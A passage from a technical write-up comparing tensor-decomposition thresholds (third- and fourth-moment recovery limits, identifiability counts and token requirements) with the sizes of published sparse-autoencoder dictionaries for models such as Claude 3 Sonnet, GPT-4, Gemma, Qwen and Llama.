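where a^{⊗k} is the product of k copies of a. Each coordinate of each a_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which makes the a_i random corners of a hypercube. The observer has to recover a_1, the component with slightly more weight than the rest. The extra weight δ gives the problem a definite answer. Without it the components would be interchangeable, and no fixed formula could single one out.

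An algorithm, in this setting, is a polynomial in the entries of T whose output is an estimate of one coordinate of a_1. Always answering zero gives a mean squared error of 1. Suppose that m grows as d^α. Wein proved that:

- if α is below k/2, some polynomial of degree C log d has an error that tends to 0;
- if α is above k/2, every polynomial of degree up to d^c has an error that tends to 1, so it does no better than answering zero.

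Here C and c are positive constants that do not depend on d. The same threshold holds for even k. In that case Wein also supplies the tensor of order k − 1, because an even-order tensor cannot distinguish a_1 from −a_1. The threshold is therefore d^{3/2} for third moments and d² for fourth moments. By a common rule of thumb, polynomials of degree D represent algorithms whose running time is roughly exponential in D, so failure at degree d^c suggests that the problem takes more than polynomial time.

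The negative result still holds when all tensors of order below k, built from the same components and weights, are also available. Adding the covariance matrix to the third moments therefore does not help polynomials past rank d^{3/2}. Rare on-off features fit this setting fairly well because their second and third cumulants are both close to the firing frequency p.

Noise matters because a trick can recover a_1 from an exact tensor. With k = 3 and δ = 0.1, the diagonal entry of T at position (α, α, α) is 1.1 times the αth coordinate of a_1, plus a sum of +1s and −1s from the other components. That sum is an integer, so the entry is 0.1 above an integer if the coordinate is +1 and 0.1 below one if it is −1. The fractional parts of the diagonal entries therefore reveal all of a_1, however many components there are. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation well above 1 to each entry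 prevents this. That noise is small compared with a typical entry, which has magnitude around 512 at m = d^{3/2} and a width of 4,096. Wein therefore treats the result as evidence of hardness only for noisy tensors. This restriction doesn't matter for language models, because an observer must estimate their moments from a finite sample.

Even with noise, Wein's theorem rules out only low-degree polynomials. These can approximate many standard techniques, including spectral methods and approximate message passing, an iterative technique from statistics. In several well-studied problems, such as finding a hidden clique in a random graph, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that works where low-degree polynomials fail. Such algorithms are known for some other problems, but Wein describes most of them as algebraic methods with almost no tolerance for noise.

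The theorem also formally implies nothing about equally weighted directions drawn from a sphere, the case that Ma and colleagues and Ding and colleagues solve. It does have consequences for a related case, in which hypercube components have arbitrary weights between 1 and 1 + δ, because an algorithm that recovered all of those components and weights could solve Wein's problem by reporting the heaviest component. Wein expects the same threshold for other natural distributions, such as Gaussian vectors.

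Researchers had suspected a barrier at this point since 2015. Evidence took so long partly because the usual proofs show that recovery is hard by showing that detection is hard, and here detection is easy. A polynomial of degree four can distinguish a sum of m random third-order components from a Gaussian tensor with the same mean and covariance whenever m is well below d³, which is about 69 billion at a width of 4,096. An observer could therefore be sure that hidden directions exist without any known fast way to find them. *Statistical-to-computational gaps in central limit theorems for high-dimensional tensors* (2026) studies a detection problem of this kind, so its bounds do not change the threshold for recovery.

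Wein also states the theorem with explicit constants, and they are large. For third-order tensors, polynomials of degree D fail once m is at least

513 D⁷ d^{3/2} / λ²,

where λ is the smallest weight divided by the largest. With equal weights and a width of 4,096, this is 134 million for D = 1 and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for D = 8. The matching positive result is no more usable at this width. It contains a factor of D^{−81} with D at least 25, so it does not cover even a single component. Both halves support 3/2 as the right exponent for very large d, and neither places a limit near 262,144 for a real model.

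Because of the factor of 1/λ², the number of components needed for the negative result rises a millionfold if firing frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000. The evidence of hardness is therefore strongest for features of similar weight, and a few very common features might be much easier to find than the rest.

The results on either side of d^{3/2} do not seem to have improved since 2022. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (November 2026) still cites the algorithm of Ma and colleagues and Wein's bound as the current results. The main algorithmic advance of the autumn concerned a different regime. In *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, Sivan (2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for tensors that satisfy Kruskal's condition, a classical test for uniqueness, or a more general test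 by Lovitz and Petrov. At order three, these tests apply to at most about 1.5d components, or roughly 6,100 at a width of 4,096, but the directions need not be random, and after finding a decomposition the user can certify that it is the only one. The algorithm assumes exact arithmetic.

### Where third moments stop determining the directions

A count of unknowns gives the ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. A symmetric d × d × d tensor has d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 separate entries, one for each way to choose three coordinates when order does not matter and repeats are allowed. Each component brings d unknowns, because its weight can be absorbed into its length. The tensor supplies at least as many equations as there are unknowns only if

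m d ≤ d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6, that is, m ≤ (d + 1)(d + 2)/6.

This threshold is about 2.8 million at a width of 4,096. In the plane, it is 2, which is one fewer than the three vectors at 120 degrees to each other.

Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, and uniqueness is the harder direction to prove. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, completed the proof that the decomposition is unique for generic components whenever m is strictly below the count. The only exception at order three is nine components in six dimensions, which have exactly two decompositions. The theorem covers random directions from a sphere when their lengths also vary freely, because they are then generic with probability 1.

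Above the count, the components can move continuously without changing the tensor, so infinitely many dictionaries fit even a perfectly measured third moment. *The Hitchhiker guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition* (2018) reports that exactly at the count, the decomposition is unique only in a few classical cases, including five components in four dimensions.

At a width of 4,096, this leaves a wide range, from 262,144 to 2.8 million directions, in which third moments determine generic directions but no known fast algorithm finds them. The upper limit is for third moments alone. Adding the covariance barely raises it, because a symmetric matrix has only about d²/2 distinct entries, compared with about d³/6 for the third-moment tensor. With fourth moments, the same count gives a limit of (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24, or about 2.9 billion, and the theorem of Chiantini and colleagues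 again confirms it, with one small exception.

### Fourth moments and their constants

Fourth moments make the problem easier because they give direct access to the products a_i⊗a_i. The fourth cumulant, rearranged into a d² × d² matrix, is a weighted sum of (a_i⊗a_i)(a_i⊗a_i)ᵀ. If the products are linearly independent, ordinary linear algebra yields their span, but not yet the individual products. Each product can also be written as a d × d matrix of rank one, a_i a_iᵀ. The remaining step is to find the rank-one matrices in the span, which is the central idea of FOOBI, an algorithm published in 2007.

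A second count shows how far this can go. Write a matrix in the space as α_1 a_1 a_1ᵀ + … + α_m a_m a_mᵀ. It has rank at most one exactly when all its 2 × 2 minors (the determinants of its 2 × 2 sub-blocks) are zero. Each minor is quadratic in the α's. The squares α_i² drop out, because each a_i a_iᵀ has rank one and so has no nonzero minors. The remaining unknowns are the products α_i α_j with i ≠ j, and there are m(m − 1)/2 of them. Treated as separate unknowns, they satisfy one linear equation per independent minor, and a symmetric d × d matrix has d²(d² − 1)/12 of those. If there are enough equations, and they are independent, every product α_i α_j must be zero. Then only one α can be nonzero, and the only rank-one matrices in the space are the ones that the algorithm is looking for. This requires

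m(m − 1)/2 ≤ d²(d² − 1)/12,

so m can be at most about d²/√6, or 0.41 d².

*Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace* (Dastidar, Weicht and Wein, 2025) shows that a modern version of this method decomposes generic fourth-order tensors with up to (d − 2)²/2 components. This matches, to first order, the bound of d(d + 1)/2 claimed in the 2007 paper. In 2023, Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan had found a mistake in the 2007 proof and could prove only (d − 1)²/4.

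The rank limit (d − 2)²/2 does not apply to moment tensors, though. It holds for tensors of the form Σ a_i⊗b_i⊗c_i⊗e_i with four separate sets of generic vectors, whereas a moment tensor is symmetric, with the same vector in all four places. The symmetric limit of 0.41 d² is lower than 0.5 d², so at some ranks the method provably works for non-symmetric tensors but provably fails for symmetric ones.

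For symmetric tensors, the best general proof covers only d(d − 1)/6 components. Dastidar and colleagues conjecture that the method works up to the count above, roughly 2.5 times as many. They proved this by computer for every dimension up to 21, where the limit is 180 components. They also ran the method on random examples of the rank-one problem, and within the conjectured limit it recovered the hidden matrices almost to machine precision. In 414 tests just above the limit, in dimensions up to 14, the worst-matched matrix always had a clear error, averaging 0.78 on a scale where 0 is perfect alignment and 1 is none. The failure is abrupt because extra solutions of the linear equations mix with the true ones, and the last step of the algorithm cannot separate them.

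That limit applies to one method, and Wein's theorem does not rule out a better constant in front of d² because it only concerns powers of d. In *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension*, Shi, Lindberg and Kileel (2025) treat the entries of a higher-order tensor as unknowns and solve linear equations for them. This is an exact counterpart of inferring the sixth moment from the third. They proved that the method works for generic symmetric fourth-order tensors with up to 2d − 1 components. They conjecture that it works for a number of components proportional to d², with a better constant than existing algorithms, and have computer-assisted proofs for dimensions 3 to 18.

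All these fourth-order results assume generic directions and an exact tensor. Generic directions can still be arbitrarily close to a bad arrangement, where a tiny error in the input could ruin the output. Smoothed analysis addresses this by starting from any arrangement of m vectors and moving each one by a small random Gaussian amount of typical length γ. A smoothed guarantee holds with high probability over those moves. Ma and colleagues proved one for a noise-tolerant variant of FOOBI with up to d²/10 directions. Their theorem tolerates some input error, though the amount shrinks as a power of d, so it is the fourth-order theorem closest to what an observer with estimated moments would need.

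At order three, smoothed guarantees stop at around d directions, although the limit for generic exact tensors is near 2d. Ma and colleagues left even d^{1.01} as an open problem. Wein notes that nobody knows whether better smoothed algorithms exist or whether random directions are easier. At order four, guarantees for both smoothed and random directions reach a multiple of d². The third-order threshold of d^{3/2} therefore depends more on the directions being random than the fourth-order threshold does.

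Constants still matter at order four, because log d is small at the widths of real models. At d = 4,096, d²/10 is d^{1.72}, d(d − 1)/6 is about d^{1.78}, and d²/√6 is d^{1.89}. A dictionary with an implied exponent of 1.8 is thus below the nominal threshold of 2 but above what anyone has proved at that width. For estimated moments, d²/10 is the safest figure, and d²/√6 is a reasonable guess at the rank the method could handle with exact moments.

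Higher-order moments would raise the thresholds again. According to *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, polynomial-time algorithms can handle about d^ℓ generic or smoothed components using moments of order 2ℓ, so sixth moments would allow about d³. But a sixth-order tensor has d⁶ entries, and third and fourth moments already take substantial resources to estimate.

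The table gives the value of each threshold at a width of 4,096 in brackets, without logarithmic factors.

| Question | Moment order | Threshold for m | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a known fast algorithm find the directions? | 3 | d^{3/2}, up to logarithms (262,144) | Random directions; small input error allowed by Ma and colleagues | Proved for large d |
| Can a known fast algorithm find the directions? | 3 | about 1.5d (6,100) | Kruskal's condition; exact tensor | Proved by Sivan |
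| Could a better fast algorithm exist? | 3 | d^{3/2} (262,144) | Random ±1 directions, similar weights, noise | Evidence against it above the threshold, from Wein |
| Do the moments determine the directions? | 3 | (d + 1)(d + 2)/6 (2.8 million) | Generic directions; exact tensor | Proved by Chiantini and colleagues |
| Can a known fast algorithm find the directions? | 4 | d²/10 (1.7 million) | Smoothed directions; small input error | Proved by Ma and colleagues |
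| Can a known fast algorithm find the directions? | 4 | d(d − 1)/6 (2.8 million) | Generic directions; exact symmetric tensor | Proved |
| Can a known fast algorithm find the directions? | 4 | about d²/√6 (6.8 million) | Generic directions; exact symmetric tensor | Conjectured by Dastidar and colleagues; proved for d up to 21 |
| Can a known fast algorithm find the directions? | 4 | (d − 2)²/2 (8.4 million) | Generic directions; exact non-symmetric tensor | Proved, but not for moment tensors |
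| Could a better fast algorithm exist? | 4 | d² (16.8 million) | Random ±1 directions, similar weights, noise | Evidence against it above the threshold, from Wein |
| Do the moments determine the directions? | 4 | (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24 (2.9 billion) | Generic directions; exact tensor | Proved |

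## Placing the dictionaries against the thresholds

A dictionary for a model of width d has more than d^{3/2} latents when it has more than √d latents per dimension. This threshold is 64 latents per dimension at a width of 4,096, about 91 at 8,192 and about 111 at 12,288. The two larger widths approximate forum guesses of about 8,200 and 12,000 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, is probably too narrow for Sonnet or GPT-4, but it shows how high their ratios of latents to dimensions could be.

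### The Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries

Each cell in the table gives m divided by d^{3/2}, with the implied exponent in brackets. The GPT-4 rows assume that OpenAI's 16 million means 2^24, or 16.8 million.

| Dictionary | Latents | d = 4,096 (d^{3/2} = 262,144) | d = 8,192 (d^{3/2} ≈ 741,000) | d = 12,288 (d^{3/2} ≈ 1.36 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, largest, trained | 33.6 million | 128 (2.08) | 45 (1.92) | 25 (1.84) |
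| Sonnet, largest, live | 11.7 million | 45 (1.96) | 16 (1.81) | 8.6 (1.73) |
| GPT-4, trained | 16.8 million | 64 (2.00) | 23 (1.85) | 12 (1.77) |
| GPT-4, live | 15.6 million | 60 (1.99) | 21 (1.84) | 11 (1.76) |
| Sonnet, middle, trained | 4.2 million | 16 (1.83) | 5.7 (1.69) | 3.1 (1.62) |
| Sonnet, middle, live | 2.7 million | 10 (1.78) | 3.7 (1.64) | 2.0 (1.57) |
| Sonnet, smallest, trained | 1.05 million | 4.0 (1.67) | 1.4 (1.54) | 0.77 (1.47) |

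The largest Sonnet dictionary is above d^{3/2} for any reasonable guess at the model's width d. Even if only live latents count, the dictionary would equal the threshold at a width of about 52,000, and the highest forum guess was 30,000. The corresponding width for the GPT-4 dictionary is about 62,000. The smallest Sonnet dictionary could be above or below the threshold, because the two are equal at a width of about 10,300, which is between the two main guesses.

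The 33.6 million trained latents also exceed (d + 1)(d + 2)/6, the largest number of generic directions that third moments can determine. This limit is 2.80 million, 11.2 million and 25.2 million at the three widths, so the dictionary exceeds it by factors of 12, 3.0 and 1.3. The dictionary would fall below the limit only at widths over about 14,190. If Sonnet really had 33.6 million features and was no wider than about 14,190, third moments alone could not identify the right dictionary.

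Counting only live latents weakens this conclusion considerably. The crossing moves down to a width of about 8,390, and the ratios become 4.2, 1.05 and 0.47. The ratio of 1.05 at width 8,192 is too close to 1 to show whether the live count exceeds the ceiling. Templeton and colleagues give the dead share as roughly 65 percent, and a share of 67 percent would put the live count below the ceiling.

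### The open dictionaries

The model widths for the open suites are public, so each dictionary has only one ratio. Gemma 3's widths range from 640 for the 270M model to 5,376 for the 27B model.

| Language model | Width d | Latents m | m / d^{3/2} | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 1,048,576 | 65 | 2.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 2,300 | 1,048,576 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 3,580 | 1,048,576 | 4.9 | 1.69 |
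| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 1,048,576 | 2.7 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope) | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 0.35 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Goodfire), Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 0.22 | 1.32 |

The million-latent Gemma dictionaries exceed d^{3/2}, as do the larger Qwen dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models. Both Llama dictionaries and the rest of the Qwen suite fall below it. McDougall and colleagues trained million-latent Gemma dictionaries at only four layers of each model. At the other layers, the largest dictionary has about 262,000 latents, which is two thirds of d^{3/2} for the 27B model.

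Dead latents could change some of these results too. The million-latent dictionary on Gemma 3 27B would have only d^{3/2} live latents if 62 percent were dead, which is about the share in the largest Sonnet dictionary. The Qwen dictionary would drop to d^{3/2} if only 29 percent were dead, but the Qwen Team reports a negligible number of dead latents.

A broader collection is just as mixed. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 released decoder matrices with widths from 576 to 4,096 and between 4.5 and 85.3 directions per dimension. √d runs from 24 to 64 over those widths, so the matrices with the most directions per dimension are above √d and those with the fewest are below it.

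The exponents partly reflect how researchers choose dictionary sizes. With a fixed 16 latents per dimension, as in most of the Qwen suite, a dictionary is below d^{3/2} at every width over 256, and the gap grows as width increases. Google offered the same sizes for every Gemma 3 model, and on the smallest model even the 16,384-latent dictionaries are almost exactly at d^{3/2}. Templeton and colleagues considered their compute budget when choosing sizes. They found that the best number of latents rises as a power of the compute used, somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. A high exponent may therefore mean the laboratory had a large compute budget or the model was small.

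### Logarithms as large as the excess

An excess of 25 to 128 times may not be decisive, because the theorems leave out powers of log d. The square of the natural logarithm of d is 69 at a width d of 4,096, 81 at 8,192 and 89 at 12,288.

Logarithmic factors lower the number of directions covered by the guarantees of Ma and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues, which puts a large dictionary further out of reach. In a hardness result, they would raise the threshold at which the evidence of hardness starts. At a width of 8,192, two logarithmic factors would raise that threshold from 741,000 to 60 million, well above the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary. At a width of 12,288, the number of live latents exceeds the threshold by a factor of 8.6, so a single logarithmic factor of 9.4 would be enough to raise the threshold above it.

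Wein's explicit constant is larger still. At a width of 8,192, the theorem requires at least about 380 million components, and no dictionary in either table is big enough for it to apply as written.

A dictionary with fewer than d^{3/2} latents may still be too large for the algorithms with proven guarantees. Llama Scope's larger dictionary has half of d^{3/2} latents, but dividing the threshold by ln d would lower it to about a quarter of the dictionary's size.

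For third moments, the comparison is informative about exponents but is weak evidence about any single dictionary. The largest Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries are in the range where theory suggests that third moments become hard to use as d grows, but nobody has shown that they are hard to use at the actual widths.

### Fourth moments

Two of the dictionaries can exceed d². The million-latent dictionary on Gemma 3 270M does, at 2.6 times d². The largest Sonnet dictionary does only if Sonnet's width is below about 5,800. At the guessed widths, it is 50 or 22 percent of d².

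Including the constants removes much of that margin. The table compares the same Sonnet dictionary with four fourth-order limits. Each cell gives the ratio for trained latents, then for live ones.

| Limit | d = 4,096 (d² = 16.8 million) | d = 8,192 (d² = 67.1 million) | d = 12,288 (d² = 151 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d²/10 (proved, tolerates small errors) | 20 / 7.0 | 5.0 / 1.8 | 2.2 / 0.78 |
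| d(d − 1)/6 (proved, exact moments) | 12 / 4.2 | 3.0 / 1.05 | 1.3 / 0.47 |
| d²/√6 (conjectured, exact moments) | 4.9 / 1.7 | 1.2 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.19 |
| d² (nominal) | 2.0 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.08 |

The choice between counting trained and live latents matters much more here than it did for d^{3/2}, where it never changed the result for this dictionary. At a width of 8,192, the trained count exceeds even the limit that Dastidar and colleagues conjecture for fourth-order methods, while the live count is below it. At 12,288, the trained count exceeds both proved limits, while the live count is below even the strictest fourth-order limit in the table.

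At a width of 8,192, exact fourth moments contain enough information to determine up to about 23 billion generic directions, so the difficulty at this order is finding them with a fast algorithm.

The million-latent dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B are the clearest case for moving from third to fourth moments. Both have more than d^{3/2} latents, but only 82 and 36 percent of d²/10, respectively. If the models had as many features as these dictionaries have latents, and the features met the theorem's other conditions, fourth moments would be enough, but third moments probably would not.

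### The argument that a model holds about d² features

A participant in the 2024 forum discussion cited theory and experiments on memorisation to guess that Sonnet has about 67 million features, the square of a width of 8,200. By that standard, 34 million latents seemed reasonable. Another comment used parameter counts instead. If an autoencoder needs about as many parameters as the language model, a 70-billion-parameter model of that width would need about 8.5 million latents.

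The capacity theory behind the first argument is about how many features a network can compute, so the fact that d² is also the fourth-moment threshold does not by itself establish a connection between the two.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier forum work. Its basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of m on-off features in one layer, when only a few features are active at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two features in that subset are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both features i and j then gives the AND of i and j. For every pair to share some neurons, each of the d neurons has to read a given feature with probability about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms.

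If the input features are themselves in superposition, each neuron also picks up interference. It reads about m/√d features, and each of these overlaps an active feature by about 1/√d, with a random sign. The overlaps add up to about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √(m/d^{3/2}).

This reaches 1, which is enough to make neurons fire wrongly, when m = d^{3/2}. The abstract of the paper by Hänni and colleagues gives this exponent both for a single layer and for deep networks with error-correcting layers, but one of the paper's theorems puts the single-layer limit near d². The exponent 3/2 arises in a similar way here and in the tensor algorithms, because both calculations add up many random overlaps of size 1/√d.

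But the d^{3/2} limit applies only to this construction, and better ones exist. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a network that computes m pairwise ANDs exactly with about √m log m neurons, even when its inputs and outputs are in superposition. Ignoring logarithms, a network of width d can therefore compute about d² features.

They also proved, mostly by counting, that networks can't do much better. Suppose a layer must be able to rearrange m features in any order, given the right weights. There are m! orders, and each requires a different setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. A d × d matrix with a fixed number of bits per weight holds only a constant multiple of d² bits, so m is at most of order d²/log d.

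The forum's figure of 67 million depends on the constant in this bound. At a width of 8,192, the counting argument allows about 3.3 million features for one square matrix with one bit per weight, and 45 million with 16 bits. A standard feed-forward block has eight times as many weights, which raises the limit at 16 bits to about 320 million. A whole 70-billion-parameter model has about a thousand times as many weights as the square matrix, and its residual stream can accumulate results from many layers. The theory therefore supports the exponent for a single layer much better than any particular number of features.

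It is also unclear whether real models could reach d². Adler and Shavit's construction assumes a small constant number of active features. Allowing v active features multiplies the required network size by about v 2^v log m. Real dictionaries often have 50 or more active latents, and 2^50 alone is more than 10^15. The upper limit may not apply to language models either, because it is for networks that must handle arbitrary rearrangements. A language model's features are related to one another, so computing them may take fewer bits.

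The exponential bound of Garg and colleagues shows that storage alone does not impose a quadratic limit on dictionary size. The number of active features, k, matters far more. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a limit on the dictionary size m for a layer of width d. Log m can reach about d/(2ck) before interference spoils the layer's detection of conjunctions, where c depends on the task and the criterion. With c = 1 and d = 8,192, this allows e^82 features when 50 are active, but only about 850,000 when 300 are. The second figure is rough because the formula assumes that d is much larger than k log k, and here it is only about five times larger.

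The average interference does not indicate a limit at d² either. Borobia and colleagues derive a floor of (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) for the mean squared interference of any linear readout. At a width of d = 8,192, increasing m from one million to 34 million features raises this floor by less than one percent.

Even a proved capacity limit wouldn't necessarily limit the dictionary's size. Hänni and colleagues show that pairwise ANDs can be read from layers that are only randomly initialised, so an autoencoder might learn directions that the language model never uses.

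The fourth-moment threshold also scales as d², but for a different reason than in the capacity argument. The fourth-order method requires the products a_i⊗a_i to be linearly independent, and at most d(d + 1)/2 of them can be. This limit depends on the number of coordinates available to an observer, while the capacity limit depends on the number of weights in the model. Adding layers or bits per weight therefore raises the model's capacity but not the moment threshold. Using sixth moments raises that threshold to about d³ for the same model.

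If a model did fill its capacity, the recovery of its features from fourth moments would depend on whether that capacity is d² or d²/ln d. A count of d² features would be about 2.4 times the conjectured limit of d²/√6. But at a width of 8,192, d²/ln d is only 7.4 million, below even the proved limit of 11.2 million for exact moments.

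## Counting the samples, memory and computing for empirical moments

The thresholds assume a moment tensor with little or no error. In practice, an observer has to estimate the tensor from N tokens and can recover a feature only if its contribution can be distinguished from the sampling error.

### Tokens for fourth moments

Suppose all m features are equally common, have unit directions and take the value 1 when active. If s features are active per token, each feature contributes a term of weight about s/m to the fourth cumulant. Suppose also that the mean-subtracted activations spread evenly over all d dimensions. The active directions on a token are nearly perpendicular, so the activation vector y has squared length about s.

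One token contributes the array y⊗y⊗y⊗y. The squares of its entries sum to ‖y‖⁸, which is s⁴, so its overall size is s². Averaging over N independent tokens leaves an error of overall size s²/√N.

Fourth-order algorithms rearrange the tensor into a d² × d² matrix. Its rank is at most about d²/2, because y_α y_β and y_β y_α are the same number. If the error has no preferred direction, it spreads over that many singular values (the strengths of a matrix along its principal directions), and each is about

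√2 s² / (d√N).

A feature stands out if its weight s/m is larger than this, which requires

N > 2 s² m² / d².

For the largest Sonnet dictionary, with 33.6 million latents, s = 100 and an assumed width of 8,192, this comes to 3.4 × 10¹¹ tokens, about eight times the 4 × 10¹⁰ that Gao and colleagues used to train their GPT-4 autoencoder. The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. With 300 active latents, the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues report, it is nine times as large. With only the 11.7 million live latents, it falls to 4.1 × 10¹⁰, almost exactly the number of tokens used for the GPT-4 autoencoder.

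At this number of tokens, the signal only equals the typical error, so a working algorithm needs more tokens. The largest singular value of a random symmetric error is about twice the typical one, which quadruples the required N. *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Hopkins, Schramm and Shi, 2022) measures the error in the same d² × d² matrix, and its guarantee requires the error to be smaller than a feature's weight by a factor of order log d. At a width of 8,192, (ln d)² is about 81, so the requirement becomes about 2.7 × 10¹³ tokens, ignoring constant factors.

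For smaller dictionaries, a different limit on N is stricter. A single token contributes s²/N, all in one direction of the matrix, so N must exceed s × m to keep this contribution below s/m. For the largest Sonnet dictionary, that is 3.4 billion tokens, far below the first requirement. Llama Scope's larger dictionary has 131,072 latents, 50 of them active, and a width of 4,096. It needs 6.6 million tokens by this limit and 5.1 million by the first formula, both of which are tiny numbers.

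A general theorem supports the first half of the derivation. *Sharp Frobenius-Norm Concentration for Sample Moment Tensors* (Chen and Sanz-Alonso, 2026) proves that the overall error of a fourth moment is of order Tr(Σ)²/√N, where Tr(Σ) is the total variance, which is s here. The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian data, meaning that extreme values along any direction are about as rare as under a bell curve.

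Language models probably violate that assumption. A token with ten times the usual norm contributes 10,000 times as much to a fourth moment, and some models produce much larger outliers. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to unit length before training. Doing the same here would limit the effect of outliers on the moments, but it would also make each feature's measured value depend on the other active features, so the cumulant identity would hold only approximately. Neighbouring tokens are also not independent, because they share a context, so N tokens provide less information than N independent samples.

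Converting the moment to the cumulant by subtracting the products of second moments adds little error if the observer computes the moment and those products from the same tokens.

### Tokens for third moments

At order three, one token contributes an array of overall size s^{3/2}, and the average has an error of s^{3/2}/√N. The plain way to flatten a cube is into a d × d² matrix. This has only d singular values, so each receives a larger share of the error, about s^{3/2}/√(dN). Comparing this with s/m gives

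N > s m² / d.

For the same Sonnet dictionary, third moments need 1.4 × 10¹³ tokens, 41 times as many as fourth moments. The ratio of the two rules is d/(2s), so third moments need more data whenever the number of active features, s, is less than half the number of dimensions, d. This way of reading the third-moment array wastes much of the data, even though the array is smaller than the fourth-moment one.

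Better flattenings recover most of the loss. The d² × d² matrix that Ding and colleagues build from two copies of the cube spreads the error over many more singular values. For independent Gaussian errors of size σ in each entry, Ma and colleagues compare an error of about σd in the plain flattening with about σd^{3/4} in a better norm, up to logarithmic factors. The error falls by a factor of d^{1/4}, so N falls by a factor of √d, about 90 at this width, to 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens. *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* (Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues, 2016) lists the same improvement for finding a single direction hidden in Gaussian noise. The full reduction is optimistic here because the sampling errors in a moment tensor's entries are not independent.

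The table applies these rules to equally common features.

| Dictionary | Width d | Active s | Fourth moments | Third moments, plain | Third moments, better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, largest, trained | 4,096 (assumed) | 100 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 4.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Sonnet, largest, trained | 8,192 (assumed) | 100 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Sonnet, largest, trained | 12,288 (assumed) | 100 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 9.2 × 10¹² | 8.3 × 10¹⁰ |
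| Llama Scope, larger | 4,096 | 50 | 6.6 million | 210 million | 3.3 million |

For Sonnet, the token counts in the third-moment columns are necessary but not sufficient, because the dictionary has more than d^{3/2} features, and at that size no known fast algorithm could recover it from the tensor even if the tensor were exact.

### Comparison with published sample bounds

Ordinary independent component analysis has as many signals as dimensions, and all the signals are active, so s = m = d. The fourth-order rule then gives 2d² samples. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (2023) uses the same kind of low-degree evidence as Wein to put the threshold for efficient methods at d² samples, up to a logarithmic factor. The rule therefore scales correctly in this case. The paper also proves that a method with unlimited computing could work with fewer samples.

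The closest published match to a sparse, overcomplete dictionary is in Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*. Their model has m independent features, each active with probability s/m, and random directions. They bound the error of the fourth cumulant along single directions by

s²/N + s²/(d^{3/2}√N),

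up to logarithms. The first term is the single-token limit again. The second is smaller than the error in the flattened matrix by a factor of about √d, because no single direction in d dimensions can line up with the error as well as an arbitrary d × d matrix can. Al-Ghattas, Chen and Sanz-Alonso (2025), in *Sharp concentration of simple random tensors*, give sharp bounds on this kind of error for sub-Gaussian data.

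An algorithm can benefit from the smaller error if it starts near the answer. Given a rough guess for each direction, the algorithm of Anandkumar and colleagues needs about s × m samples, or s²m²/d³ if that is larger. For the Sonnet dictionary at a width of 8,192, this is 3.4 billion tokens, a hundredth of the number needed with the flattened matrix. Without a guess, it needs s × m² samples, and the proof covers only dictionaries whose size is proportional to d. The extra factor of m arises because their method of finding a starting point tolerates an error of only about 1/d of a feature's weight.

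A sparse autoencoder could supply the initial guesses. We would refine each decoder direction with fourth moments and check whether it moves. This check would be weaker than a decomposition from scratch because it could not find features that the autoencoder missed. But it would need about as many tokens as laboratories already collect, at least for features of average frequency.

Algorithms for dictionary learning, the general problem of finding a dictionary in which data are sparse, give a second comparison. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, do not use moment tensors at all. They test whether two samples share a feature by taking their inner product, group the samples into overlapping clusters with one cluster per feature, and estimate each direction from its cluster. They need samples of order

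(m²/s²) log m + m s² log m.

At m = 33.6 million and s = 100, this is about 8 × 10¹², ignoring constants. The first term again grows as the square of m, so quadratic growth is not unique to moments.

It can also be avoided. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) analyses a method that alternates between estimating which features are active and correcting their directions. The method needs only about m × s samples per step, up to logarithmic factors, and the same number to find its starting point. The main theorems assume that m is at most a constant multiple of d, although m can be larger if fewer features are active. Both dictionary-learning results also require s below roughly √d/log d, which is about 10 at a width of 8,192. Real dictionaries have 50 or more active latents, so neither result covers them.

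### Rare features

Real features are not equally common. A feature with frequency p contributes a weight of about p, while the sampling error comes from all tokens and stays the same. The fourth-order rule becomes

N > 2 s⁴ / (d² p²).
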